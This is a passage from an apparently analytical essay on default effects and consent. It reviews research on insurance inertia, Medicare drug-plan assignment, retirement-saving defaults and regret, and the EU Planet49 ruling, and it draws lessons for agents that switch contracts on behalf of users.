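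The last row is the closest to Handel's firm, but it still shows a gain. Another likely reason for the difference is what people could get by switching. At the firm, the plans differed only in how they divided up medical bills. An employee who moved to a cheaper plan saved money but left others to pay more and, if they disliked risk, gave up some useful protection. In Handel's ideal outcome, everyone is in the most generous plan. In California, people who switch can also find an insurer or set of doctors that suits them better, which benefits them without taking anything from anyone else.

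The California gain depends on an estimate of inertia that may be too high, if Pakes and colleagues' criticism applies to it as well. Saltzman and colleagues report that people would still gain overall unless more than 80% of the measured inertia was a real cost of switching. They also found similar results when they kept the part of inertia they could link to networks of doctors. However, their simulation leaves out introductory discounts like the ones British home insurers offered, and such discounts would probably shrink if customers switched more often.

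In the California simulation, removing inertia also led about 3% of consumers to give up insurance entirely. Some may have judged correctly that it wasn't worth the price to them. Others may have underestimated their risk of illness, a mistake that inertia had kept them from acting on.

Software that moved millions of healthy people out of generous plans in the same month could have a large effect on other people's premiums, though one household's switch has almost none. An agent still has little reason to keep its user in a plan that costs too much, because that user's staying would barely help the people who need generous cover. Regulators and employers are better placed to protect those people. Handel suggests that they use risk adjustment and larger subsidies for generous plans, which would let people switch freely with less harm to those who stay.

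## Medicare drug plans assigned at random

People who stay in a health plan they chose may do so because they still prefer it. That explanation is much weaker if the plan was assigned at random. Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance programme that Heiss and colleagues studied, randomly assigns plans to older people on low incomes who don't choose one. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) uses government records from 2007 to 2015 to examine what these people did next.

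### How the lottery works

Part D's Low-Income Subsidy pays a member's premium up to the average of the premiums that plans in the region propose, so plans that charge no more than that average are free to the member. The researchers studied people who also had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. These members paid only a few dollars for each covered drug in any plan, so the plans differed mainly in which drugs they covered. In New York in 2009, six of the nine free plans covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor. A patient in one of the other three could pay the full price, take a similar drug or change plans. Members could change plans at the start of any month.

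Medicare assigns plans at random on three occasions:

- When someone with Medicaid turns 65, Medicare draws a free plan and enrols them in it unless they choose another.
- When a plan's premium rises above the limit, the members Medicare had placed there by default get a letter in October. Unless they act, Medicare moves them on 1 January to another free plan, usually drawn at random. Members who chose the plan themselves stay in it and pay the difference.
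- When a plan closes, Medicare reassigns all its subsidised members, including those who chose it.

Each occasion gave the researchers a natural experiment, in which rules or chance sort people much as an experimenter would. People assigned a plan that suits them should be no different, on average, from people assigned one that doesn't. If members stay silent because they have looked at their plan and like it, those whose plan suits them should stay silent much more often than the others.

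Among new members, 16% opted out before their cover began, and 45% had made a choice of their own within five years. With five free plans, random assignment gives one person in five their favourite, so at least 64% of new members (100 − 16 − 20) started in a plan other than their favourite without opting out. This assumes that everyone has a single favourite. Someone who takes one pill that every plan covers has no reason to care which plan they get, so a low opt-out rate doesn't by itself show that people were neglecting anything important.

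### When the default changed

The second experiment compares members of plans with premiums just below the limit with members of plans just above it. Insurers propose premiums before anyone knows the average, so a plan near the limit ends up on one side or the other largely by luck. Fewer than 1% of members below the limit, where the default was to stay, changed plans by January, compared with about 97% of those above it. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimate that the new default moved 96.0% of members to another plan, with 93.6% going passively to the plan Medicare had drawn and 2.4% picking a new one themselves.

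Reassigned members could have kept their old plan for a few dollars a month and continued getting the same drugs. Only 0.5% returned to it during the following year. If they had stayed in earlier years because they liked the plan or wanted to avoid the disruption of leaving, many more should have kept it or gone back.

The new premium may have led some people to leave their plans. To check, the researchers looked at members who had chosen the same plans themselves, and who faced the same premium but would still stay by default. The share of these members who left was about 20 percentage points higher when the plan stopped being free, so the premium can explain at most a quarter of the effect.

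When economists compare what people do under two defaults, as they also do for retirement saving, they learn most about the people who end up with the same option under both. About 3% of members did so here. The rest stayed in one plan for as long as Medicare kept them in it, and then accepted another.

### How little a bad match mattered

The researchers defined a plan's *fit* for a person as the share of that person's earlier prescriptions it covered. They ranked the free plans available to each person by fit and divided them into fifths, so everyone had the same chance of being assigned a plan from their own worst fifth, however ill they were.

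Changing the default cut drug spending, including what Medicare, the insurer and the patient paid, by an average of 6.4%, or about $213 a year. Spending fell 12.6% for people who were assigned a plan from their worst fifth and 4.3% for everyone else. Calculating the effect separately for each fifth gives slightly different figures. The table shows these alongside the rise in active choice, for all members and for the tenth whose available plans differed most in fit. The changes in spending and active choice are relative to members whose default was to stay in their plan.

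| Fit of the plan drawn | Drug spending, all members | Active choice, all members | Drug spending, most at stake | Active choice, most at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst fifth | −13.2% | +7.3 points | −30.0% | +7.6 points |
| Second worst | −8.2% | +6.3 points | −13.1% | +5.3 points |
| Middle | −6.3% | +5.4 points | −8.5% | +4.3 points |
| Second best | −5.5% | +5.1 points | −14.0% | +4.4 points |
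| Best fifth | −2.5% | +5.0 points | +1.1% | +3.4 points |

People with the most at stake were more than twice as likely to choose their own plan if they were assigned a bad one, but even then fewer than 8 in 100 did. The pattern had hardly changed two years later, although by then these patients must have found out at the pharmacy that their plan didn't cover some of their drugs.

Because plans were assigned at random, the last column also gives a rough estimate of how common silent approval was. About 4 in 100 people would have chosen for themselves if assigned a bad plan but stayed silent if assigned a good one, assuming that nobody would have done the reverse. They make up about one in 23 of the people who were assigned a good plan and said nothing. If an observer initially thinks a member is equally likely to have a plan from the best or the worst fifth, the member's silence should lower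 the chance of the worst fifth from 50% to 49%. An active choice should raise it to 69%.

The spending figures probably overstate the harm. Prescriptions fell by only 0.5% and days' supply by 1.5%, so many patients seem to have switched to cheaper drugs without taking much less medicine. If all drugs of the same type worked equally well, the average loss would be 2.1% instead of 6.4%, and the 30% loss in the table would be about 10%. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues consider this assumption extreme because, for example, older and newer antipsychotics are not interchangeable. They found no clear change in spending on other medical care, which might have risen if patients had become sicker, but that estimate was imprecise.

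### Passing attention

In Handel's model, and in most others that divide inertia by cause, people act once the gain exceeds a fixed hurdle. To fit the results for the patients with the most at stake, the hurdle would have to be almost nothing for 3.4% of them, up to $1,040 a year for 4.2%, and above $1,040 for the other 92.4%. The researchers find such a lopsided split implausible, particularly because these patients have no deductibles to compare. However, the $1,040 figure is based on valuing drugs at full price. If patients value them at less, the hurdle would be smaller and easier to believe.

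The researchers favor an explanation based on what they call *mental gaps*. On this account, whether people pay attention depends on reminders, memory or mistaken beliefs, and hardly at all on what they stand to lose. Some members may not know that they can change plans, or that plans cover different drugs. This would also help explain why other studies report such large switching costs. Those studies infer the cost from how much people give up by staying, which is misleading if people don't respond to how much they would lose.

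The third experiment tests whether the same people choose a plan each time. When 84 free plans closed, all 32,852 of their members in the sample were given a new random default. Across the original enrollment and this one, 26.5% of them chose a plan on exactly one of the two occasions. If fixed differences in the hurdle explained the earlier results, only about 4% would have. Of the members who had picked the closed plan themselves, 25.6% also picked its replacement, compared with 7.7% of those who had joined by default.

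To turn this into an estimate, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues gave each person *i* an attention score on each occasion *t*:

*A*<sub>it</sub> = *c*<sub>i</sub> + *k*<sub>it</sub>

Here *c*<sub>i</sub> is the person's lasting attentiveness and *k*<sub>it</sub> is a passing shock, such as a reminder or a new illness, that is redrawn each time. The person makes a choice if the total is at least zero. Both follow bell curves, and the estimated spread of *c*<sub>i</sub> is the one that best reproduces how often the same people chose twice. Lasting differences account for about a third of the variation in attention and passing shocks for two-thirds. Age, sex, race and health together explain only about 3%.

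By these estimates, an average person has a 16% chance of making a choice on any one occasion. Even someone more attentive than five in six people has only a 38% chance.

The model is rough because it treats joining a plan and replacing a closed one as the same kind of decision, although people chose more than twice as often when joining. It also assumes that shocks on different occasions are unrelated, but attention appears to fade gradually. After adjustment for age, health and other differences, people who had only just chosen the closed plan were 24 percentage points more likely than the others to choose again. The gap shrank by about 4 points for each year they had been in the plan.

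Three-quarters of the Medicare enrollees who had chosen a plan in the past did nothing when they faced random assignment to a new one. If five plans were available, at most 20% of these past choosers can have drawn their favourite, so more than half silently accepted one they liked less. An agent therefore cannot assume that a user who compared insurers carefully three years ago, and has not replied to this year's renewal notice, read the notice and was content. Past activity makes it more likely that a user will act again, especially if it was recent, but it is weak evidence that today's silence is a decision.

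Medicare's own rules give more weight to past choices. CMS, the agency that runs the programme, leaves "choosers", people who picked their own plan, where they are unless their plan is closing or leaving their area (CMS, *Reassignment*). A member who picked a free plan years ago therefore stays in it after it starts to charge, whether or not they have noticed. Cubanski and Damico (2026), in *Medicare Part D Enrollment, Premiums, and Cost Sharing in 2026*, report that about 0.6 million of the 4.2 million subsidised people in stand-alone drug plans are in plans that charge them a premium. Some of them probably want their plan's list of covered drugs, and others may not have looked at their options since they joined.

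### Good defaults and deliberately bad ones

If people neglect their choices, a planner can try to give each person a default that suits them. Some economists, including Carroll and colleagues in 2009, have argued that it can be better to set a default bad enough to shock people into choosing, because they may then end up with a plan they want.

A worse default can help procrastinators. Suppose that choosing a plan takes effort worth $100, and that a procrastinator gives future gains half their proper weight. They will switch only if the default costs them more than $200. If the default is $150 worse than their best plan, they keep it and lose $150. If it is $250 worse, they switch and lose only the $100 of effort, which leaves them $50 better off. A person who weighs costs and gains correctly would already have switched from the $150 default, so the worse one doesn't help them. Someone who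 notices the choice only by chance will usually lose the full $250, and would lose more if the default were worse still.

Brot-Goldberg and colleagues put these cases into one formula. In slightly simplified notation, the benefit per person of making the default $1 better is

(1 − *a*) − *m* × *g*

where *a* is the share of people who choose for themselves, *m* the share who stop choosing because the default has improved, and *g* the average amount those people lose by stopping, after allowing for the effort they save. Everyone who accepts the default gains the dollar. A deliberately bad default can be best only if *m* and *g* are both large. If *m* is close to zero, the planner should simply make the default as good as possible.

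In the Medicare data, *m* was tiny. Among people with the most at stake, being assigned a plan from the worst fifth instead of the best fifth led an additional 4.2% of them to choose their own plan, while 92.4% accepted the bad one. For the bad default to be better overall, each extra chooser would have to gain about 22 times what each passive person lost. But the extra choosers had little to gain, because the good default would already have given them one of their best plans.

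The researchers therefore conclude that well-matched defaults would help this group. Maine already assigns plans using records of the drugs people take. In an earlier version of the study, Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2021) also saw little scope for reminders aimed at inattentive people, because it is hard to predict who they will be.

### Other people and other measures of fit

The members in the main experiments were about 77 on average, had low incomes and often had several chronic illnesses, so choosing may have been harder for them than for most people. The subsidy also hid much of the cost of a bad plan. In California, where households paid part of their own premiums, Drake and colleagues found that a large change in the premium made people much more likely to look at their options. In the Medicare study, members who had chosen a plan in the past were more likely to leave over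 a new charge of a few dollars a month than passive members were over losing coverage for hundreds of dollars' worth of drugs. Doing nothing after a visible price rise may therefore be better evidence of consent than doing nothing after a loss that never appears on a bill.

Medicare also has fewer free plans to match people with than it did during the study, when 92% of members had at least five. *Medicare Part D in 2025*, by the health-policy research organisation KFF, puts the average at two. Reassignment still matters because 1.2 million people of all incomes will lose a stand-alone drug plan at the end of this year, according to KFF's *More Than 4 Million Medicare Beneficiaries Will Have Their Medicare Advantage* (2026). But a matched default will not help much if only two plans are free and neither covers a patient's drugs.

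Matching also requires the planner to know what suits each person. Drug plans are an unusually easy case, because pharmacy records show what a patient takes and each plan publishes what it covers. But the study's main measure gives every prescription the same weight and doesn't account for drugs the patient may need next year. Much of what a customer might value in a landline, such as a company they trust, doesn't appear in any record. If the planner measures fit badly, most people will accept the wrong plan as readily as the right one, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that the matching worked.

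## Retirement saving: choices under two defaults, and regret

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a savings plan into which employees pay part of their salary. The employer often adds a contribution, called a *match*. Under *opt-in* enrolment, new employees have to sign up. Under *automatic enrolment*, the employer signs up everyone who doesn't refuse. Some employers have changed from one system to the other, so economists can compare what similar employees do when inaction means saving and when it means not saving.

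### One company, two defaults

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studies a large health care and insurance company that began automatically enrolling new staff in its retirement plan in April 1998. Anyone who did nothing paid 3% of salary into a money market fund, a cautious investment. Among staff with 3 to 15 months of service, 86% of those hired under the new rule were in the plan, compared with 37% of those hired the year before. A year later, 49% of the earlier group were in the plan.

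The change raised participation most among groups that had seldom joined. Participation ranged from 13% to 68% across pay groups before the change, and from 80% to 95% after it.

The default also influenced how much people saved. Of the participants hired under automatic enrolment, 76% contributed exactly the default 3% of pay, a rate that only about 10% of other participants had. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. If non-participants count as saving nothing, average saving across all new staff rose only from about 2.7% of pay to 3.8%. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of new staff would have joined anyway at a different rate, but stayed at 3%. Most people who signed up for themselves chose 6% or more, so the default probably led many in this group to save less. An agent that sets up something modest for its user may likewise stop the user from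 choosing something better.

### When employees had to decide

Another company, in financial services, had no advertised default until November 1997. New staff had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k), and only about 5% did not. The company then switched to a phone system, and staff had to call to join. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues compared about 2,200 people hired before the change with about 2,300 hired after it.

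Three months after joining the company, 69% of employees who had to choose on a form whether to join the plan were in it, compared with 41% of those who had to ring to join. If the two groups wanted the same things, nearly half of the employees who had not rung (28 of every 59) would have said yes on a form, so their inaction was not a refusal.

The later records suggest that many of these people were putting off enrolling. The telephone group took 30 months to reach the enrolment rate that the form group reached in three. The gap between the groups narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half.

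The company changed other things at the same time, such as letting staff borrow from their accounts, but most of these changes made the plan more attractive and should have raised enrolment in the telephone group. The form group also believed that anyone who missed the 30-day deadline had to wait until January, which may have hurried some of them, but that can't explain a difference that was still there after two years.

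Carroll and colleagues compared the contribution rates people chose under the deadline with the rates similar people had after 30 months of the telephone system. The averages were about the same, and the rates under the deadline varied less among people of similar age, pay and family status. This suggests that the deadline didn't make people choose carelessly, although, as the researchers note, less variation could also mean that people took less account of their own circumstances.

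### Smaller effects in the long run

If many people who don't sign up are only delaying, automatic enrolment should matter less as time passes. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine companies that introduced automatic policies between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after their company's change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant saving rate that would have produced the amount actually left in the plan at the end of the job, after withdrawals and forfeited matches.

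Automatic enrolment on its own raised this rate by an average of 0.6% of income. The full calculation puts the average effect of the nine companies' policies at 0.6%, whereas calculations in the style of the early research, using only the first year and optimistic assumptions, would have put it at 2.6%.

Employees who had to sign up raised their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically, which removed much of the initial difference. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) found the same pattern in over 100 American plans and a British survey. The gains from automatic enrolment at 12 months had become modest by 36 months, though automatic enrolment still made savings less unequal.

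Choukhmane's model can reproduce this with a switching cost of only about $250. According to Choi and colleagues' description of an earlier version, this is partly because new employees often have little to gain by joining quickly. They may leave before the employer's match is fully theirs, so some of those who wait are behaving sensibly.

Withdrawals explain more of the shortfall. In the study of nine companies, people who left their employer took 42% of the money in their accounts as cash. Some of them made no decision at this stage either, so the withdrawals don't show that they had never wanted to save. An employer may close a departing worker's account if it holds less than $1,000, and pay out the money unless the worker asks to move it to another retirement account. Automatic enrolment creates many of these small accounts, and the payout default can then undo the saving.

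People may also fund the extra saving in ways they would rather avoid. Reuter (2024) reviews recent studies in *Plan Design and Participant Behavior in Defined Contribution Retirement Plans* and reports that people finance some of it with debt. An agent that looked only at the pension account would miss the debt and count the extra saving as a success.

### Opting out of automatic increases

Some plans also raise each employee's contribution every year unless the employee objects. An agent does something similar when it changes a contract on its user's behalf and leaves the user free to reverse the change. Earlier research put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues found that, at 21 companies, contributions actually rose for only 43% of employees on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the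 third.

Acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that the increases may have been more noticeable in their own sample. Website design may also matter. At Vanguard, people who change their contribution see a screen with their earlier answer about automatic increases already selected, while two other administrators cancel future increases for anyone who makes a change. Changing a contribution could therefore count as continued acceptance at Vanguard but as an opt-out at the other two.

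In Britain, the minimum default contribution to workplace pensions rose from 2% of income to 5% and then 8% without a significant rise in opt-outs. Employees may have been content with the higher contributions, but opting out also meant giving up more money, because the employer contribution rose from 1% to 3%.

Employees respond more to larger deductions. Beshears, Guo and colleagues report in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* that after a year, 75% of employees had opted out of a default that took 12% of their income. Few people in the Medicare drug plans acted on a bad match, but employees can see a deduction of this size in every pay packet.

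Awareness also mattered in Germany, where the public pension system began enrolling low-income employees automatically. In *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found that participation rose by 23 percentage points even though most people actively opted out. The default had a stronger effect on people who didn't know whether they were enrolled. An agent that changes a user's contract should therefore check that the user knows about the change before treating silence as approval.

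### Working out preferences from two defaults

Suppose 90% of a company's employees save when it enrols them automatically, and 50% save when they must sign up. Traditional revealed preference analysis would give two different answers about what they want. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much we can learn from the two figures together, even if each employee has faced only one default.

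The method relies on people who go against the default. Someone who signs up when the default is not to save presumably wants to save, and would have stayed in the plan under automatic enrolment. Someone who opts out of automatic enrolment presumably doesn't want to save, and would not have signed up under the other default. This divides the company's employees into three groups.

| Share of employees | If they must sign up | If enrolled automatically | Preference |
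|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Save | Save | Saving |
| 10% | Don't save | Don't save | Not saving |
| 40% | Don't save | Save | Unknown |

Goldin and Reck call people *consistent* if they would make the same choice under both defaults. Here 60% are consistent, and five in six of them prefer saving. In general, if *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share who save when they must sign up and *p*<sub>1</sub> the share who save when enrolled automatically,

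share of consistent people who prefer saving = *p*<sub>0</sub> / (*p*<sub>0</sub> + 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83%

The share of all employees who want to save could be anywhere from 50%, if none of those who follow the default want to, to 90%, if all of them do. Data on more employees would not narrow this range, because it results not from sampling error but from the fact that following the default doesn't show whether someone wants to save.

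The figures also limit what an agent could infer about one employee. If the employee was enrolled automatically and has never changed anything, the chance that they want to save is between 56% (50 in 90) and 100%. If they had to sign up and never did, the chance is between zero and 80% (40 in 50). Opting out under the first system, or signing up under the second, is much clearer evidence of what an employee wants.

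Goldin and Reck applied the method to the company that Madrian and Shea had studied. In their sample, 49.1% enrolled when they had to sign up and 85.9% when the company enrolled them. So 63.2% would have made the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of that group preferred saving. An analyst has to add an assumption about the other 36.8% to say more about them.

| Assumption about people who follow the default | Share of them who prefer saving | Share of all employees |
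|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They are no keener on saving than consistent people | 0% to 77.7% | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| They want what consistent people of the same age, sex, race and pay want | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| They are the people with least to gain by choosing | 56.1% | 69.2% |

Some evidence supports the assumption in the second row. In groups of employees where more people were consistent, a larger share of the consistent ones preferred saving. If the same is true within groups, people who follow the default are less likely to prefer saving than those who choose for themselves. The final row rests on a stronger assumption, that among otherwise similar employees, people follow the default because the choice makes little difference to them. Many of them would be nearly indifferent, which is why the estimate for them is closer to half.

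### How the assumptions can fail

The calculation works only if the default doesn't change people's preferences. If employees take automatic enrolment as advice from their employer, it may change what they want. Madrian and Shea thought that many employees had taken the company's default as advice, particularly its choice of fund. Goldin and Reck reply that staff who had joined under the old rules would have moved their contributions to the new 3% default if they had seen it as good advice, but they didn't. That is reasonable evidence about the contribution rate, but it is less conclusive for new staff, who had less experience to weigh against the company's apparent recommendation.

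The people facing each default must also be alike. Random assignment guarantees this, as it did for the Medicare plans, but most studies of pensions compare people hired at different times. The effects of a recession or a new recruitment policy between the two dates could be mistaken for an effect of the default.

The method also assumes that people who choose the same option under both defaults really prefer it. Suppose the 10% who refuse to save under either default do so because they give too much weight to this month's pay, and would disagree with that decision when calmer. The method would still count them as preferring not to save. It can correct for mistakes that the default causes, but it can't distinguish people who make the same mistake under both defaults from people with a firm preference.

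The last assumption is that nobody does the opposite of the default. This could fail if some people dislike having a decision made for them and opt out of a plan they would have joined on their own. If 10% of the employees in the example were like this, they would make up everyone who opts out under automatic enrolment, and 10 of the 50 percentage points who join when they have to sign up themselves. Only 40% of employees would definitely want to save, and nobody would have shown a settled preference against it. The possible range for the share of all employees who want to save would widen from 50–90% to 40–100%. At the real company, dropping this assumption lowers the minimum from 49.1% to 35.0% and removes any upper limit.

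Goldin and Reck suggest narrowing the range with a change that makes people more likely to choose for themselves without altering what they want, such as a simpler form. Suppose the company gives a shorter form to a random half of its staff. With this form, 65% join when they have to sign up, and 85% stay in when they are enrolled automatically. The share who are consistent rises from 60% to 80%. Of the 20% who have started to choose for themselves, three-quarters want to save, since 15 percentage points now sign up and 5 opt out. The range for all employees narrows to 65–85%.

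An agent can do something similar for one person by asking an easy question. The form that Carroll and colleagues studied nearly did this for a whole workforce.

### Is opting out a real cost?

Even if an employer knew exactly how much each employee wanted to save, it would not know which default was best for them. That also depends on what it costs people to make a choice. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, describe each person as acting as if leaving the default cost them an amount *γ*. They leave only if

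gain from their preferred option > *γ*

This describes what people do, whether or not the cost is real. The true cost is *π* × *γ*, where *π* is a number from 0 to 1. If all of *γ* is effort that people are right to avoid, *π* is 1. If people don't think about the choice, *π* is 0, because thinking about it would have taken no effort that matters. If they overestimate the effort, *π* is between 0 and 1.

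Suppose an employee would gain $300 by changing their contribution, but acts as if changing would cost $400, so they keep their current contribution. If the true cost is $400, they were right, and an employer that made them choose would leave them $100 worse off. If the true cost is $50, they have missed out on $250. Their behaviour is the same in both cases, so no record of it can show which cost is the true one.

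When the true cost is low, the employer should get everyone to make an active choice. When it is high, forcing a choice is the worst policy, and the employer should pick a default that few people will want to leave. In Goldin and Reck's data from one company, the dividing line was a true cost of about 8% of the apparent cost, or $160 for the median employee. Above that, the best default was the contribution rate that earned the largest employer match.

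An earlier study by Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) was more reassuring. It found that the best default contribution hardly changed across several explanations of why people stick with defaults. Goldin and Reck argue that this holds only if the employer has to choose among ordinary defaults, and that an employer that can also make people decide has to judge whether opting out is a real burden. Bernheim and colleagues considered a penalty on the default that would push people into choosing, but warned that it could badly hurt anyone who still did nothing. That warning doesn't apply to an employer that removes the default, although someone must still decide what happens to people who never return the form.

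Experiments can help show why people stay with a default. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a salary-linked savings account. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% match would have. The researchers attribute most of this to the mental effort of thinking through different ways to save, and to *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate burdens and benefits. The mental effort is at least partly a real burden. Economists usually treat present bias as a mistake, but a person who would rather have the money now may disagree.

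People can also make poor decisions when they do choose. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requiring a decision works best when people differ a lot in what suits them and tend to procrastinate, and that a good default is better when people don't understand the options. They think employees can reasonably be asked how much to save, but that their savings should be invested according to a default.

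An agent can do most of the comparing of options itself, so asking the user is a better policy for an agent than it was for an employer with a paper form, provided the user understands the question. But if the agent asks about every £10 saving, each answer may not be worth even two minutes of the user's time.

### What people say they regret

Asking people afterwards whether they are happy with what happened may not avoid these difficulties. Choi, Laibson and colleagues reported in *Defined Contribution Pensions* (2002) that 68 of every 100 employees they surveyed thought they were saving too little. Of those 68, 24 planned to save more in the next few months, and 3 of them did. One reading is that the other 21 were procrastinating. Another is that saying "I should save more" requires no sacrifice, while doing it means spending less.

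In *Saving Regret* (2018), Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues surveyed Americans aged 60 to 79, and nearly 60% wished they had saved more. The researchers found little sign that people who tend to put things off had more of this regret, as would be expected if procrastination were to blame. Regret was more closely linked to bad luck, such as unemployment or large medical bills.

Someone who lost their job and therefore regrets not having saved may have made a sensible decision with what they knew at 35. They now know what happened to their earnings, how investments performed and that they lived to 70. They may have forgotten what they spent the money on, and wishing they had saved it doesn't require them to give up anything they bought. Such regret is useful evidence of what a person wants now, but weak evidence that they wanted something different at the time or that an agent should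 have overruled them.

### Regret over switching and over staying

An agent unsure what its user wants might also consider how the user would feel about a wrong decision. In *The Psychology of Preferences* (1982), Kahneman and Tversky described two investors who had each missed out on $1,200. One had sold the better shares, while the other had considered buying them but decided against it. When asked, 92% of people said the one who had sold would feel worse. If this carries over to household contracts, losing £100 after switching will hurt more than losing £100 by not switching.

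Later research has reproduced this result but found limits to it. Feldman and Albarracín (2017), in *Norm Theory and the Action-Effect*, found that the difference weakened when people read that action was normal. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, asked people about football coaches whose teams had just lost. If the team lost again, people expected a coach who had kept the same players to feel more regret than one who had changed them. By the same logic, a household that knows it is overpaying may regret staying more than it would regret a switch that turned out badly.

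Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, found that people at first regret their actions more, but when they look back over their lives, they tend to regret what they didn't do.

Most of these experiments asked people to imagine how someone else would feel about a decision that person had made themselves. When an agent makes the switch instead, the user may feel less regret and more anger, because they can blame the agent. A user who approved the switch took part in the decision and may feel differently from one who found out about it when the first bill was wrong.

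One of the two losses is also easier for the user to notice. A household whose new supplier botches its bills knows straight away, but one that stays on an expensive tariff may never find out what it could have saved. An agent that minimised complaints would therefore switch too rarely. The user can weigh the two risks fairly only if the agent also reports what staying has cost.

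## Silence as consent: the Planet49 ruling and paternalism

An agent that seeks its user's approval but doesn't expect an answer can send a notice that takes effect unless the user objects, such as "We will switch you on Friday unless you reply." If the user doesn't reply, the agent makes the switch and counts the silence as consent. European judges considered a similar claim in a case about a lottery website.

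### A box that was already ticked

In September 2013 Planet49, an online gaming company, ran a promotional lottery in Germany. People entering gave their name and address and saw two checkboxes. The first was empty, and they could enter only if they ticked it, which let sponsors contact them with offers. The second was already ticked, and leaving it ticked allowed Planet49 to set cookies, small files that would record which products they looked at on its advertising partners' websites.

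The first box also relied on inaction. A link beside it opened a list of 57 companies, each with an "Unsubscribe" link. If a user didn't unsubscribe from enough of them, Planet49 would choose up to 30 for that user.

Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Planet49. A Frankfurt appeal court saw nothing wrong with the second box, because the text was clear and users would realise they could untick it. The German Federal Court of Justice had doubts and referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband eV v Planet49 GmbH* (2019), the CJEU ruled that a box the user has to untick cannot produce valid consent.

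Part of the court's reasoning was that it is practically impossible to find out whether a user who left the box ticked had agreed. The user might not have read the text, or even noticed the box. Economists have the same trouble working out why customers don't switch.

The rest of the court's reasoning was about what "consent" means. EU law had defined consent to the use of personal data as an "indication" of a person's wishes, which the court took to require active behaviour. The history of the cookie rule supported this reading. The rule originally gave users a right to refuse cookies, but in 2009 legislators changed it to require that users had "given" their consent.

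The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the older data protection law in May 2018, is more explicit. It defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or "a clear affirmative action". Its preamble adds that "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent."

These two lines of reasoning can lead to different conclusions. Suppose Planet49 had surveyed its users and found that 95% of those who left the tick in place had read the text and were happy with it. That would have mostly resolved the worry about evidence, but on the CJEU's reading the users would still not have consented, because consent requires a person to actively indicate it and being content is not enough.

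Even a tick that the user adds doesn't prove understanding, since plenty of people click "accept" without reading. But requiring one shifts the consequence of inattention from the user to the company, because someone who overlooks an empty box hasn't consented.

Planet49 also argued that pressing the button to enter the lottery showed consent to the cookies. The CJEU disagreed, because consent must be specific and cannot be inferred from agreement to something else. By the same logic, a user who asks an agent to compare tariffs has not agreed to change supplier. The court also held that users must be told how long the cookies last and whether third parties can read them. It did not decide whether consent is freely given when it is required to enter a lottery, because the German court had not asked. An agent that stopped working for users who refused its suggestions would raise the same question.

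In Ofgem's collective switch trial, suppliers passed on customers' details unless the customers opted out. Under the Planet49 ruling, those customers' silence would not have counted as consent. The trial was not necessarily unlawful, because the GDPR allows some uses of data on grounds other than consent.

### Goods nobody ordered

Planet49 was about data, but EU law has a similar rule for some sales. In *inertia selling*, a company might post someone a book they never asked for, with a note saying that they owe £20 unless they return it within two weeks. The Consumer Rights Directive (*Directive 2011/83/EU*; European Parliament and Council, 2011) exempts the consumer from paying and states that the absence of a response "shall not constitute consent".

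The exemption extends to services, digital content, water, gas and electricity. So if an agent switched a household to a new electricity supplier with an unanswered message as its only authority, the household might be able to argue that it owed the new supplier nothing. This would depend largely on national law, because the directive leaves the general rules on how contracts are formed to each country, according to a judgment published by the legal database BAILII.

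### Subscriptions that renew in silence

Companies can nevertheless rely on silence to renew a contract. For years one sentence in the EU's rules on financial services sold at a distance contained both principles. The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) rewrote the relevant article, and its wording applied until 18 June 2026, according to the legal information service Better Regulation. Under that wording, not replying to an unsolicited supply did not count as consent, but national laws that permit "tacit renewal" were unaffected.

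The usual justification for automatic renewal is that the customer agreed to it in the original contract, so their later silence leaves that agreement in place rather than creating a new one. Automatic renewal also protects people who want to keep the service but forget to act.

This justification weakens with time, because the customer may have forgotten the term and the price may have risen. As with the Medicare drug plans, an earlier choice is a poor sign of whether someone is still paying attention.

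Silence is weakest as evidence of consent when a free trial turns into a paid subscription, because the customer's only real decision may have been to try something for free. In an EU survey cited in Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 7*, 29% of consumers reported that free trials often became paid subscriptions without their realising this would happen. According to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 4 Digital Subscriptions*, traders must currently tell customers beforehand that they will have to pay unless they cancel.

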